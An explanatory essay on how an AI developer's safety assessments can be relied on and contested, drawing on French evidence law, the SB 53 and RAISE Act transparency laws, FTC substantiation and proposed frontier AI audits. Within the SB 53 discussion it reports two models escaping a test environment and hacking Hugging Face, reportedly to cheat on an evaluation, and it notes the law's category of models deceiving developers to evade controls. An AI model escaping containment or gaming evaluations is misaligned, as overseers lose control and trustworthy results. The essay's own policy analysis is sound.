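# When outsiders can rely on and contest an AI developer's safety assessment

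## What it means for a safety assessment to be opposable

AI developers publish safety assessments of their own models, which document their judgement of each model's risks and whether its safeguards are adequate. An assessment is opposable when someone can invoke it with effect against a party that has had a fair chance to contest it. The word comes from French law, where lawyers use it in disputes over contracts, property and expert evidence. It has no settled use in writing on AI.

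In a hypothetical case, a developer releases a chatbot with a long report that includes the sentence "With its safeguards in place, the model is safe for general release." Six months later, a user follows the chatbot's advice on combining two medicines and ends up in hospital. She wants to use the report because, forty pages after that sentence, it mentions that testers got dangerous dosing advice from the model in long conversations. A clinic that chose the model over a rival because of the sentence wants its money back. A regulator wants to know which tests the sentence was based on and whether they support it. The developer wants to cite the same sentence as proof that it took proper care.

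The clinic, the developer and the user want different things from the same report. The clinic wants to hold the developer to what it wrote, and the developer wants other people to accept the report. The user wants to quote one page against the developer and dispute another, pointing out that she took no part in the tests and has never seen the results. It helps to ask who is invoking the report and against whom, because asking only whether it is valid doesn't resolve these disputes.

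### The French word and its three senses

The Quebec government's dictionary of terms, from the Office québécois de la langue française, defines *opposabilité* as the quality of a right or act that its holder can invoke against a third party. Its entry for the adjective, *opposable*, gives "enforceable against third parties" as an English equivalent, which is too strong, because a contract can affect outsiders without their owing or being owed anything under it. Under the French Civil Code, in the English translation from France's Ministère de la Justice, a contract creates obligations only between the people who made it. Everyone else must still respect the situation it creates, and may rely on it to prove a fact.

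French law students learn that opposability works in two directions. Lisanti, in *Les principes de l’effet relatif et d’opposabilité du contrat*, gives the example of an owner who promises someone first refusal on a property and then sells it to another buyer. A buyer who was complicit in breaking the promise owes damages to the person who was promised first refusal, even though the buyer never signed the agreement. Conversely, an outsider harmed by a breach of contract can sue the party in breach. Since a 2006 ruling, the outsider has to prove only the breach and the harm it caused, not a separate fault.

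Carried over to safety assessments, the word has three senses worth keeping apart.

An assessment can be opposable to its author, meaning that outsiders can use it against the developer who wrote it. Several rules in the Civil Code support this. If two parties sign a sham contract to hide a secret one, they cannot rely on the secret contract against outsiders, but outsiders may rely on it against them. Records that a business must keep count as proof against the business. A statement in which someone acknowledges a fact to their own disadvantage is an admission, and the page about dosing advice that the injured user cites looks much like one. However, the rule on business records covers documents that a business "must hold or create", so it may matter whether any law obliged the developer to write the report. A person who relies on such records also cannot keep only the favourable parts,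 so the user who cites the page on dosing would have to accept the sentence about general release as well.

An assessment can also be opposable by the developer to others, as when the developer uses it to defend itself. The Code's rule that no one can create their own title does not exclude a self-written safety report. The law firm Reed Smith explains in a 2020 note on French expert evidence that this rule applies only to the proof of legal instruments, such as contracts. Facts, including how a chatbot behaves, can be proved by any means.

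The developer may instead use the report against the user, by saying that it warned her. French scholars disagree about the basis of opposability. Rouvière (2020), in *La construction du concept d’opposabilité*, discusses an essay by the jurist Pierre Crocq, who tied opposability to publicity. On Crocq's account, when the law requires someone to publish a right, publication creates an irrebuttable presumption that outsiders know of it. Rouvière answers that the concept could equally be based on which right came first, regardless of what anyone knew. Their dispute is about property and security interests, but a warning only makes sense on Crocq's version, because it relies on the reader's knowledge. Crocq also accepted that the presumption has limits where publication is optional or the information is incomplete, and both limits would be a problem for a developer who points to page 140 of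 a voluntary report.

In the remaining sense of opposability, an assessment counts against a party only if that party had a fair chance to challenge it. This mostly limits how the developer can use its own report against others. It does little to protect the developer from the report, since the developer wrote it and so had a say in its contents.

This sorting is a convenience, and French lawyers use others. In the 2016 thesis *L'opposabilité des droits et libertés*, Roulhac studied the word in French public law, where a statute had created an "opposable" right to housing without defining the term. Roulhac found three main meanings in use. A right may be called opposable if its holder, its object and the person who owes it are all clear enough to act on, if a court action exists to enforce it, or only if the holder actually gets the thing promised, such as a house.

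### Expert reports from one side

The French rule on expert reports commissioned by one party most clearly shows the link between opposability and a fair chance to contest. The leading case concerned a camper van that burned in 1999. A German insurer, Huk Coburg, paid the owner and then sued the manufacturer, Trigano, and its insurer for about €30,500. Its evidence was a report by an expert it had chosen, who traced the fire to faulty wiring in the van's electrical unit. The defendants pleaded the report's *inopposabilité*. They had played no part in it, and they said it was technically thin. The Paris court of appeal found for them and added that nothing suggested a joint examination of the burnt van would still be useful.

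The Cour de cassation (2012), France's highest civil court, upheld that result, with judges from several of its chambers sitting together. It held that a judge must examine any document that a party has properly filed and that both sides have been able to discuss, but may not base the decision exclusively on an expert report made at one party's request. Huk Coburg lost because it had no other evidence.

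The rule is milder than the word *inopposabilité* suggests. A digest of appeal rulings from the French Cours d'appel (2020) includes a 2014 case in which nobody had summoned a builder's liability insurer to the expert's investigation. The court held that the expert's report was neither void nor "inopposable", because the insurer had been able to discuss it in court. But the judge could use the report only if other evidence corroborated it, and had to say what that evidence was and how much weight it carried.

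The Cour de cassation ruled in May 2020 that the commissioning party cannot fix the problem by inviting the other side to the inspection. Reed Smith describes the case, a dispute over less than €2,000 for the repair of an outdoor staircase. The client's expert had summoned both the contractor and the contractor's insurer to the inspection, but the first court relied on that expert's report alone, and the Cour de cassation quashed the judgment. The firm also reports a common criticism, which has some force, that what should matter is whether the parties had a real debate and whether the judge examined the evidence closely, and that formally requiring a second document guarantees neither.

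The court has since made an exception for an expert whom both sides choose. Loyer (2026), in *Précisions sur l’exception contractuelle en matière d’expertise amiable*, comments on a ruling of 8 January 2026 about the reconstruction of two dwellings. The owners' contract with the firm managing the works obliged both parties to use an expert chosen by mutual agreement. The appeal court had found the firm liable on that expert's report alone, and the Cour de cassation let the judgment stand. Loyer notes that the parties remained free to criticise the expert's conclusions in court. The World Law Group's *Out-of-Court Expert Reports* (2026) interprets the ruling as holding the parties to their agreement, made before any dispute, to let this expert settle the technical question. It adds that a judge may still set such a report aside for serious irregularities or a lack of impartiality.

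If a French court treated a developer's safety assessment like any other expert report commissioned by one party, the judge would have to examine it but could not rule for the developer based on it alone. Paying an outside laboratory to run the tests would not obviously change that, since the laboratory would still be working at one party's request. A clinic with bargaining power could negotiate a contract that has both parties choose the evaluator, and a court might then be able to base its judgment on that evaluator's findings alone. An injured user will almost never be able to negotiate such a term.

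### *Mantovanelli v. France*

French courts place more trust in an expert whom the judge appoints. The judge may reject that expert's findings but, as the World Law Group observes, rarely does. It therefore matters when the other side gets a chance to object. In *Mantovanelli v. France* (1997), the European Court of Human Rights had to decide how late that chance could come.

Jocelyne Mantovanelli was 20 when she entered a clinic in Nancy in January 1981 with an infected thumb. Over the next fourteen months surgeons operated on her repeatedly, using the anaesthetic halothane each time. She developed jaundice, fell into a hepatic coma and died in March 1982. Her parents believed that repeated halothane had destroyed her liver, and they sued the public hospital. In 1985 the administrative court appointed a medical expert and asked, among other things, whether the hospital had used halothane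 in accordance with accepted practice. The expert read the medical files and interviewed five members of the hospital's staff, including the anaesthetist and the surgeon who had last operated. French procedure required him to tell the parties the dates of these steps, but he did not tell the parents, who saw only the finished report. He concluded that the use of halothane had been wholly appropriate.

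Within two weeks the parents asked the court to set the report aside and order another. The court agreed that the procedure had been irregular but refused. In 1988 it dismissed their claim based on the facts in the report, which it said the parents had not disputed. An appeal failed in 1992.

The European court held, by five votes to four, that the parents had not had a fair hearing. The majority accepted that they could have made submissions on the finished report, but was not convinced that this gave them "a real opportunity to comment effectively". The expert had to answer the same question as the court hearing the case, and it lay in a technical field outside the judges' knowledge, so his report was likely to dominate their view of the facts. The people he interviewed worked for the opposing side, and the parents never got to question them. Because the French courts refused a second report,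 the parents could have objected effectively only before the expert filed the first, and there was no practical obstacle to letting them take part.

Four judges disagreed, and their argument is serious. Three of them pointed out that the parents had more than three years between receiving the report and the hearing, during which they could have hired their own doctor to challenge its findings. Judge Pettiti, dissenting separately, added that they had asked for a new report without giving a scientific reason to doubt the old one. The best reply is that a hired doctor could have criticised the reasoning but would still have relied on answers that five hospital employees gave in the parents' absence. It is a close call whether this limitation justified the result, as the vote suggests.

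The majority also limited its ruling. The right to a fair hearing applies to proceedings before a tribunal, and the court declined to hold that parties must always be allowed to attend an expert's interviews or see every document the expert uses. The ruling therefore gives nobody a right to sit in on a developer's safety tests. But much of its reasoning about when a late chance to comment is worth little also applies to AI. Testing a model is technical work that few judges could assess without help. A developer's conclusion that its model is safe may be the very point a court or regulator has to decide, and the people who know most about the tests work for the developer.

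The same reasoning can protect a company. In *Steffensen* (2003, available on BAILII), German authorities had accused a food manufacturer of breaking food rules after analysing samples of its products taken from shops. EU law gave the manufacturer a right to a second opinion on the samples, but it was unclear whether anyone had told it about them. Citing *Mantovanelli*, the EU's Court of Justice told the German judge to ask whether the results were technical and likely to dominate the case, and whether the defence still had a real opportunity to comment on them. If admitting the results would make the hearing unfair, the judge had to exclude them. By analogy, a developer would have a fair ground of complaint if a regulator claimed to have broken its chatbot's safeguards but kept the method secret.

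### The common-law vocabulary

English and American lawyers do not ordinarily speak of a report's opposability. They divide the same concerns into several questions, two of which are about the document itself. Admissibility is whether the court may consider the document, which in common-law systems depends largely on the hearsay rule and the tests for expert testimony. Weight is how far an admitted document should persuade. In these terms, the French rule of 2012 makes a one-sided report admissible but limits its weight.

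The other two questions concern the contest as a whole. One is who bears the burden of proof, and so loses if a fact is not established. Usually it is whoever makes the claim. Under the French Code, for example, a person who claims performance of an obligation must prove that the obligation exists. The law can shift the burden with a rebuttable presumption, a fact that the court takes as true until the other side disproves it. Suppose the injured user's expert and the developer's expert are equally convincing on whether a safeguard failed. The user loses if she bears the burden, but the developer loses if the law presumes the failure. The burden matters most when evidence is scarce or one party holds all of it.

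The standard of proof is how convinced the court must be. In most civil cases the claimant must show that a fact is more likely than not, which English lawyers call the balance of probabilities and Americans the preponderance of the evidence. A criminal court must be sure beyond reasonable doubt, a much higher standard, which courts avoid expressing as a number. A judge who thinks it 60 per cent likely that the developer knew its statement was false could find for the clinic on that point in a civil suit, but a criminal court would have to acquit on the same evidence.

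The standard of proof is different from the level of risk that someone is willing to accept, though the two are easy to confuse. Suppose the developer claims that fewer than one conversation in ten thousand produces dangerous dosing advice. A civil court applying the "more likely than not" standard decides whether that claim is probably true. It doesn't decide whether the model is probably harmless, and the standard doesn't allow a model to harm people up to half the time.

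### The documents that developers publish

Four kinds of material turn up constantly in arguments about AI safety, and they commit a developer to different things.

A system card, which some companies call a "model card", is the report a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. It consists largely of statements of fact about that model at one point in time.

A frontier AI framework sets out a developer's rules for assessing and managing severe risks from its most capable models, such as help with building biological weapons. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework are examples. Because a framework describes what the developer will do, the natural complaint is that the developer did not follow it.

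An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, and someone offers the result as evidence. A typical evaluation gives the model several hundred prompts and counts the dangerous answers. The count applies only to that version of the model, those prompts and that set-up, so any wider conclusion needs an argument.

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Because it sets out the steps from test results to conclusion, a critic can accept the results and still dispute a step. This is much harder when the developer offers only a sentence about general release.

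### A working test

A working test for whether an outsider could use one of these documents has four conditions, drawn from the concerns above. No court or statute sets them out in this form, and they are not part of French doctrine, though the first two and the last resemble some of the meanings that Roulhac collected.

The assessment must make a claim definite enough that some finding could show it to be wrong. "In our tests the model gave dangerous dosing advice in 3 of 1,000 long conversations" qualifies, because a clinic could run a thousand long conversations and compare the results. "Safe for general release" barely qualifies, because it leaves open how safe, for whom and in what use.

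To be opposable, a safety assessment must have an identified author who is answerable for it. If a report carries only a brand name, an injured user may not know whether to pursue the parent company, a subsidiary or the contractor that ran the tests. Naming individual researchers does not help her if none of them has any obligation to her.

There must be evidence that others can examine. It need not be published, since an opposing expert could inspect test records under a duty of confidence, but it has to survive. Huk Coburg had a burnt-out van and no prospect of a joint inspection, and a user whose injury involved a model version that the developer has since deleted would have much the same problem. The evidence also has to be available while an objection can still change something, which was the Mantovanellis' difficulty.

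Finally, there must be a forum that can impose a consequence, such as a court that can award damages, a regulator that can fine a company or order a product off the market, or an arbitrator under a contract. Harsh reviews from other researchers do not meet this condition because the developer is free to ignore them, though they may embarrass it into correcting its report.

The answers can differ between outsiders. In the invented case, a regulator with the power to demand the test logs could satisfy every condition for the dosing claim. The clinic might too, if its contract incorporated the report and gave it access to the results. The user can read the same claim and go to court, but she may still fail because she cannot get the evidence.

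## The first view: publish the assessment and punish false statements

The most direct way to give a safety assessment force is to make the developer publish it and to penalise lying in it. Before anyone outside the company uses a new model, its developer has run the tests, seen the failures and heard its own researchers' worries. A legislature that wrote detailed technical rules would be guessing at much of this, and its guesses would be out of date within a few releases. If the developer has to put its own judgement in writing, outsiders get the best-informed account available, and they can cite it if they later challenge the developer.

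California adopted this approach in Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing shortly before the bill passed, records two further arguments for it. The first is that an early duty to disclose would make it harder for AI developers to hide what they know about risks, as cigarette companies did with smoking and lung cancer. The second came from Anthropic, which supported the bill and argued that, without a law, developers of powerful models could face growing pressure to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to keep up with rivals. Requiring every large developer to publish would ease that pressure, because none would gain much by being the first to stop.

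The approach also appeals to people who are wary of regulation. John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argues in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that mandated transparency is the right place to start because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

### "Trust but verify"

SB 53 grew out of SB 1047, a more demanding bill that Newsom vetoed in September 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers to adopt safety protocols before training a model and to hire outside auditors. Fines could have reached 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used in training, and 30 per cent for repeat offences. After the veto, Newsom commissioned a group of experts to advise on what to do instead.

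*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended an approach it called "trust but verify", without endorsing any particular bill. The state would draw on developers' expertise and let them describe their own practices, within clear standards for what they must publish, and would have mechanisms to check their safety claims independently. The report based this partly on case studies of consumer products and the energy industry. It also recommended legal protection for outside evaluators and whistleblowers, and a system for reporting harm after release.

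*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), written with a Carnegie Endowment team led by Scott Singer, defends the approach as a way out of an "evidence dilemma". A government that regulates AI too early may entrench rules that don't work, and one that waits for proof may not get it until a disaster happens. Compulsory disclosure produces evidence in the meantime, so that later rules can be better. This is a good argument for starting with disclosure but a weaker one for stopping there, which the Carnegie team does not propose. They say that California still has to strengthen its system for evaluating and assessing models. The team is also not a detached judge of the approach, since Singer was a lead writer of the 2025 report too, and one of that report's three leaders, who also worked on the Carnegie study, has since joined Anthropic.

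SB 53 relies far more on trust in developers than on verification of their claims. This is the main complaint of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, whose *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that "mere transparency is insufficient" given the growing evidence of danger from biological weapons and cyberattacks. How fair the complaint is depends on the details of the law.

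### What SB 53 makes a developer publish

The act, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, defines two tiers of developer. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting both the original training run and later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. Most of the act's duties apply only to large frontier developers.

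The act covers only "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed type: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; or the model's escape from its developer's or user's control. The act therefore doesn't cover the harm to the user who went to hospital after following a chatbot's dosing advice, or page forty of the system card, however badly that page misdescribes the tests on dosing.

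A large developer's first duty is to write and publish a frontier AI framework. Section 22757.12 of the California Business and Professions Code lists ten topics the framework must address, including how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies when a model crosses one, how it uses outside assessors and how it secures the model against theft. The developer chooses the content, so even a framework with high thresholds and loose safeguards may comply if it describes an approach to each topic.

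Once the framework is published, however, the developer must "implement" and "comply with" it, and failure to do so is itself a violation. This turns a formerly voluntary promise into a legal duty, which may be the most important thing the act does. The developer can still change the framework. It must review the framework every year, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version within 30 days with a justification, which nobody has to approve.

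The second document is a transparency report, due no later than the release of each new or substantially modified model. All frontier developers must include basic facts, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and the other steps they took under the framework. A system card containing this information counts as the report, so at least part of a large developer's system card is now compulsory in California, like the business records that the French rule covers.

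Models can also do damage before release, when only the developer's staff are using them. To cover this period, the act requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. They send these summaries every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so a clinic or a researcher cannot obtain them by asking the state.

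A hack in July 2026 showed why the period before release matters. Two OpenAI models escaped a secure testing environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, reportedly to find information that would let them cheat on an evaluation. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, then asked California to go beyond reporting and require developers to monitor models during training and testing. It isn't clear that the act would require a developer to report such a hack. Most of its categories of "critical safety incident" involve death, injury or damage on a catastrophic scale. The other covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

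### False statements and the good-faith exception

Section 22757.12(e) of the act prohibits frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. A large developer also may not make such a statement about whether it is following its framework. The ban also covers statements outside the documents that the act requires, so it applies to a blog post or an interview as well as a system card. The act exempts a statement that the developer made "in good faith" and that was "reasonable under the circumstances".

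The exception applies only if the developer made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable. Suppose a large developer writes that its new model gave novices no meaningful help with biological weapons in testing, and this turns out to be wrong. If the developer had seen results showing substantial help, it did not write in good faith, and the exception does not apply, however plausible the statement looked to readers. If it sincerely believed the statement but had tested only an older, weaker version of the model, it acted in good faith but perhaps not reasonably, so it could still be punished for carelessness. If it ran the tests that a careful developer would have run at the time, and the model's abilities came to light only later, the exception protects it.

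To win a penalty over that sentence, California's Attorney General would have to prove that the developer is large, that the sentence concerns catastrophic risk, that it is false or misleading, and that the inaccuracy is material. In other areas of law, an inaccuracy is usually material if it would matter to a reasonable reader. A true sentence can still be misleading, for example if the developer reports only the tests in which its safeguards held.

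It is less clear who has to prove the exception. Courts often require the defendant to prove that an exception to a general ban applies, and the wording ("This subdivision does not apply to...") fits that reading. But the Assembly committee's analysis describes the clause as clarifying what a false or misleading statement is. On that reading, the Attorney General would have to prove bad faith or unreasonableness. The difference could decide a lawsuit, because the developer holds the evidence of what its staff knew and what tests they ran.

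SB 53 provides no audit and no new power to inspect those files, but it protects employees who work on critical safety risks if they report a violation to the Attorney General. These insiders may well be the most realistic source of proof. Once an employee shows that reporting contributed to a punishment, the developer must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have acted the same way anyway. The act does not similarly shift the burden of proof to the developer when the dispute is over the safety statement itself.

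A breach of the duty to comply with a framework is easier to prove than a false statement, because the good-faith exception applies only to the ban on false statements. If a developer promises in its framework to have an outside test done before every release and then skips one, the Attorney General needs to show only the promise and the omission. The developer's sincere belief that the test was unnecessary would not be a defence under the act, though it might affect the size of the penalty.

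Section 22757.15 of the California Business and Professions Code bases that penalty on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. The clinic that chose a model because of a false sentence cannot use SB 53 to get its money back, but it can still sue under other law because the act leaves existing rights and remedies in place. In the first section's terms, the act makes an assessment opposable to its author, but only by the Attorney General.

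The penalty clause also has a gap, because it applies only to large developers, while the ban on false statements about catastrophic risk covers all frontier developers. A frontier developer with $400 million in revenue that lied about its model's ability to help build weapons would violate the ban but owe no penalty under the law.

### How the bill lost its audits and most of its penalty

The Assembly committee had approved a stronger version of SB 53 earlier in 2025. By the hearing on 11 September, late amendments had added the good-faith exception and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also removed the independent audits due to start in 2030 and the whistleblower protections for contractors. They raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million and made reporting of internal-use assessments confidential instead of public. *California's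 AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that the bill had been weakened after lobbying by the technology industry.

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations still called $1 million excessive for what might be a paperwork error, and asked for at least 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty. They had a point about paperwork, though the act already ties the amount to the severity of the violation. But $1 million looks small as a deterrent to a deliberate lie. It is 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue that a company must exceed to count as a large developer, and the biggest developers earn many times that threshold. Penalties for several violations could add up to more, but the act gives no rule for counting violations. If one false sentence appears in a system card, a blog post and an interview, a court will have to decide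 whether that is one violation or three.

The exception is easier to defend than the cut in the penalty. Testing for catastrophic risk is an immature science, and developers will sometimes be wrong despite doing good work. A rule that punished every material error would give them a strong reason to write as little as possible. The loss of the audits weakened the "trust but verify" reasoning more, because an auditor could have told the Attorney General when there was something to investigate. Illinois has since included an audit requirement in its own law.

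### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). The version the legislature first passed set maximum penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a repeat. The final version lowered these maximums to $1 million and $3 million.

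Much of New York's final text copies California's. For example, the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026) contains the same ban on false statements, with the same exception. The laws differ mostly in the detail New York demands and in who supervises the developers. These differences appear in that section, in the penalty clause in the New York State Senate's *Violations* (2026), and in the amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*.

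| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Content of the framework | How the developer "approaches" ten topics | "In detail", how the developer "handles" the same ten topics |
| Schedule for internal-use summaries | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule that the state office agrees to |
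| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has good reason to believe, that one occurred |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Who can sue for the penalty | The Attorney General only | The Attorney General; the act creates no private right to sue |
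| Power to make further rules | Mainly to recognise equivalent federal rules on reporting incidents | A new office in the Department of Financial Services may write rules and consider additional reporting duties |

The words "in detail" could matter a good deal, because in California a developer can argue that two bland sentences on a topic describe its approach. New York's Attorney General could respond that two sentences are not detail, and the new office could write a rule setting how much is enough. Large developers must also file a statement with the office that identifies the company, its main owners and a contact person, and renew it every two years. That should make clear which company is responsible for a document that carries only a brand name. An injured user is no better off than in California, because New York's act explicitly rules out private lawsuits under it.

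### The duty to have evidence first

US advertising law has long dealt with companies that know more about their products than their customers do, and it requires more than honesty. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, treats a factual claim about a product as implying that the company has a reasonable basis for it. A company that makes the claim without that evidence has deceived its customers, even if the claim later proves true. Lawyers call this the substantiation rule, and the FTC set it out in 1972 in a case about Pfizer's advertisements for a sunburn remedy.

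The FTC's 2025 case against Workado, formerly called Content at Scale AI, applied the rule to a claim about AI performance. Workado sold a tool meant to detect whether a person or an AI system had written a text. According to the FTC's notice in the Federal Register (2025), the company claimed "over 98 percent accuracy" across all types of text from programs such as ChatGPT and Claude. The FTC alleged that independent testing found the tool to be 53 percent accurate on general-purpose content. At that rate, it would make about 470 mistakes in 1,000 such texts, compared with fewer than 20 at the advertised rate.

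The complaint also explained the gap. Truth in Advertising's *2025 Deceptive Ad Trends* quotes it as saying that Workado told customers the model behind the tool was trained on blogs, Wikipedia and essays, when it was trained on abstracts of scholarly articles. Workado had not built or trained the model itself, and it had not tested whether the tool would be as accurate on the marketing copy and other plain text that its customers typically submitted.

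Two sources describe this figure differently. Truth in Advertising, a consumer watchdog, says the tool correctly identified 53.2 per cent of AI-generated text. The FTC's announcement describes the figure as the accuracy rate on general-purpose content, which would normally include human writing too. If the FTC's description is right, the tool was hardly better than a coin toss, as an FTC official said. If Truth in Advertising's is right, the tool was still a poor detector, but it could have been a good deal better than a coin toss if it almost never mislabelled human writing as AI-generated. Either way, the figure is far below the advertised 98 per cent.

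Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations, according to the FTC's *Decision and Order*, so no court ruled on them. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues* reports that the Commission approved the final order on 28 August 2025. The order requires the company to keep the evidence behind its claims, notify customers and report to the agency each year for four years. Workado may not advertise the accuracy of its detection products without what the FTC calls "competent and reliable evidence" that they are as accurate as claimed.

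The same reasoning fits many safety claims. Suppose a developer advertises that its safeguards block 98 per cent of requests for dangerous medical advice, but it tested them only on single questions in English, while users hold long conversations in many languages. Under the substantiation rule, the FTC could ask for evidence about the use that the claim covers. A developer with no such evidence would violate the rule, even if nobody had measured the true rate. SB 53 allows a similar inquiry through the words "reasonable under the circumstances", but only after the statement is found to be false or misleading. The FTC's rule also has no threshold of 50 deaths, so it could cover the dosing claim that falls outside SB 53.

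It governs only claims that a company makes to sell a product, and a developer could argue that an appendix to a system card is research, not advertising. The FTC enforces it, so the clinic again has to persuade an official to act. Workado's claim was also easy to test, because anyone could run a few thousand texts through the tool and count the mistakes. Nobody can run an equivalent test of a claim that a model will not help cause a catastrophe. *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims*, a note from the law firm Crowell, observes that even for ordinary performance claims, it is not yet settled what counts as competent and reliable evidence.

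### Silence and vagueness

Critics object that penalties for false statements give companies a reason to say less. A developer that publishes nothing about biological weapons runs no risk of being penalized for a false statement about them. If it must write something, "we take biological risk seriously and apply appropriate safeguards" is much safer than a number. By this argument, the developers that were most open before the law run the greatest risk if they remain as open.

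Supporters reply that publication is compulsory. In California, a large developer that leaves out its framework or its summary of risk assessments faces the same maximum penalty as one that lies, so it can't escape liability by staying silent. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, has already alleged that OpenAI failed to publish risk assessments it had committed to (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). The good-faith exception also makes it safer to publish specific results, because a developer that reports one from a properly run test faces little risk of a penalty if it later proves wrong.

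The reply answers the worry about total silence, but only for large developers and the listed topics. Smaller frontier developers need to publish only the basic facts about a model and are free to say nothing about its dangers. The reply also doesn't cover what developers used to disclose voluntarily, beyond what the act requires. An executive who might have spoken frankly in an interview about a frightening test result has a new reason to decline, because the ban covers interviews and no duty requires giving one.

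The reply is much weaker against vagueness, because the act requires developers to address topics without setting a level of detail. The duty to publish "summaries" could allow a single sentence reporting that the developer assessed the model under its framework and found the remaining risk acceptable. The duty to comply with the framework gives developers another reason to be vague. A promise to run a specified test on every model before release is easy to break and easy to prove broken, and good faith is no excuse. A cautious lawyer reviewing a draft framework would have reason to replace it with a promise to test "as appropriate", which is hard to break and hard to prove broken. SB 53 would penalise the change only if the framework no longer described an approach to the topic at all.

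## The second view: independent auditors whose conclusions others can rely on

An outsider can hardly check whether a developer has kept a promise to test "as appropriate". Someone who could read the test records, rerun some of the tests and question the staff could find out what testing the developer thought appropriate and whether it did that testing. The basic argument for audits is that most customers and regulators will never see the evidence behind a safety assessment, but they could rely on a qualified examiner who has seen it.

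The case for auditors holds even when developers have good reasons for secrecy. A system card that described exactly how testers got past a safeguard would help others do the same, and some findings about biological weapons are too dangerous to publish. Heavier penalties for false statements cannot solve that problem, but an auditor bound to confidentiality might. An audit could also save a lot of repeated work, since a thousand hospitals could read one report instead of each testing the same model. And it could help careful developers compete with careless ones, which can otherwise make the same claims at less expense.

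*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) turns this argument into a detailed proposal. It defines an audit as a third party with "deep, secure access to non-public information" rigorously verifying a developer's safety and security claims and evaluating its practices against relevant standards. Several of the 48 authors work for organisations that test AI systems, such as METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, which could get more work if audits became normal.

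### What the auditors would examine

The proposal covers deliberate misuse of a model, unintended behaviour that harms users or others, theft of models or data, and wider social effects such as addiction or encouragement of self-harm. This is much broader than the "catastrophic risk" in California's SB 53. For example, that law leaves out dangerous dosing advice, which would be within an auditor's ordinary scope under the proposal.

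Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, because an audit of one product can produce a true report that misleads its readers. Suppose a hospital wants a chatbot to answer patients' questions about their medicines, and an auditor has approved the developer's public chatbot. The hospital may receive a customised version that the auditor never saw. The developer may loosen a filter a week after the audit. A model that refuses a dangerous request in a chat may still do harm when other software breaks the task into steps and feeds them to it separately. And a thief who copies the model from a poorly guarded training system gets it without the safeguards the auditor tested.

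Auditors would therefore examine the company's models and the software around them, how it makes and records its safety decisions, and its computing hardware. Records of what the chips were doing can reveal a large model that nobody had mentioned.

### Four levels of assurance

An auditor who spends three weeks with a chatbot has grounds to claim less than one who spends two years inside the company. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, so that readers can tell these audits apart. They call their cost estimates highly uncertain.

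| Level | Time | What the auditor can see | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Typically a few weeks | Several versions of the model, through the interface that outside software uses; the model's written reasoning; an overview of safeguards; the company's written statements about itself | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Also some of the model's internal scores, samples of usage logs, safety cases, records of decisions and past incidents, and staff across the company | $1 million or more |
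| AAL-3, high | Several years, continuously | Also the full internals of every model, detailed records of computing use, and any system, process or decision the auditor asks about | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Also training data, tamper-evident logs across the company's systems, and its facilities at short notice | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, the auditor runs its own private tests, makes a limited attempt to break the safeguards and otherwise relies largely on what the company says. A typical conclusion would be that, in three weeks of testing, "we found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". Such an audit can catch dangerous abilities that appear under standard tests, and glaring gaps between the company's policies and its documents. It would miss an ability that takes skill to draw out, or a written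 policy that nobody follows. Brundage and colleagues admit that some other fields would not call this an audit.

An AAL-2 auditor repeats a sample of the developer's tests, checks that the model it examines is the one customers get, and asks staff how release decisions work in practice. It could then report that it had reproduced the developer's results and that the developer had followed its release rules for this model. These checks would expose sloppy work and cherry-picked results, but they might not expose sustained deception, because the auditor still assumes that the developer is not actively misleading it and that the areas it sampled are typical.

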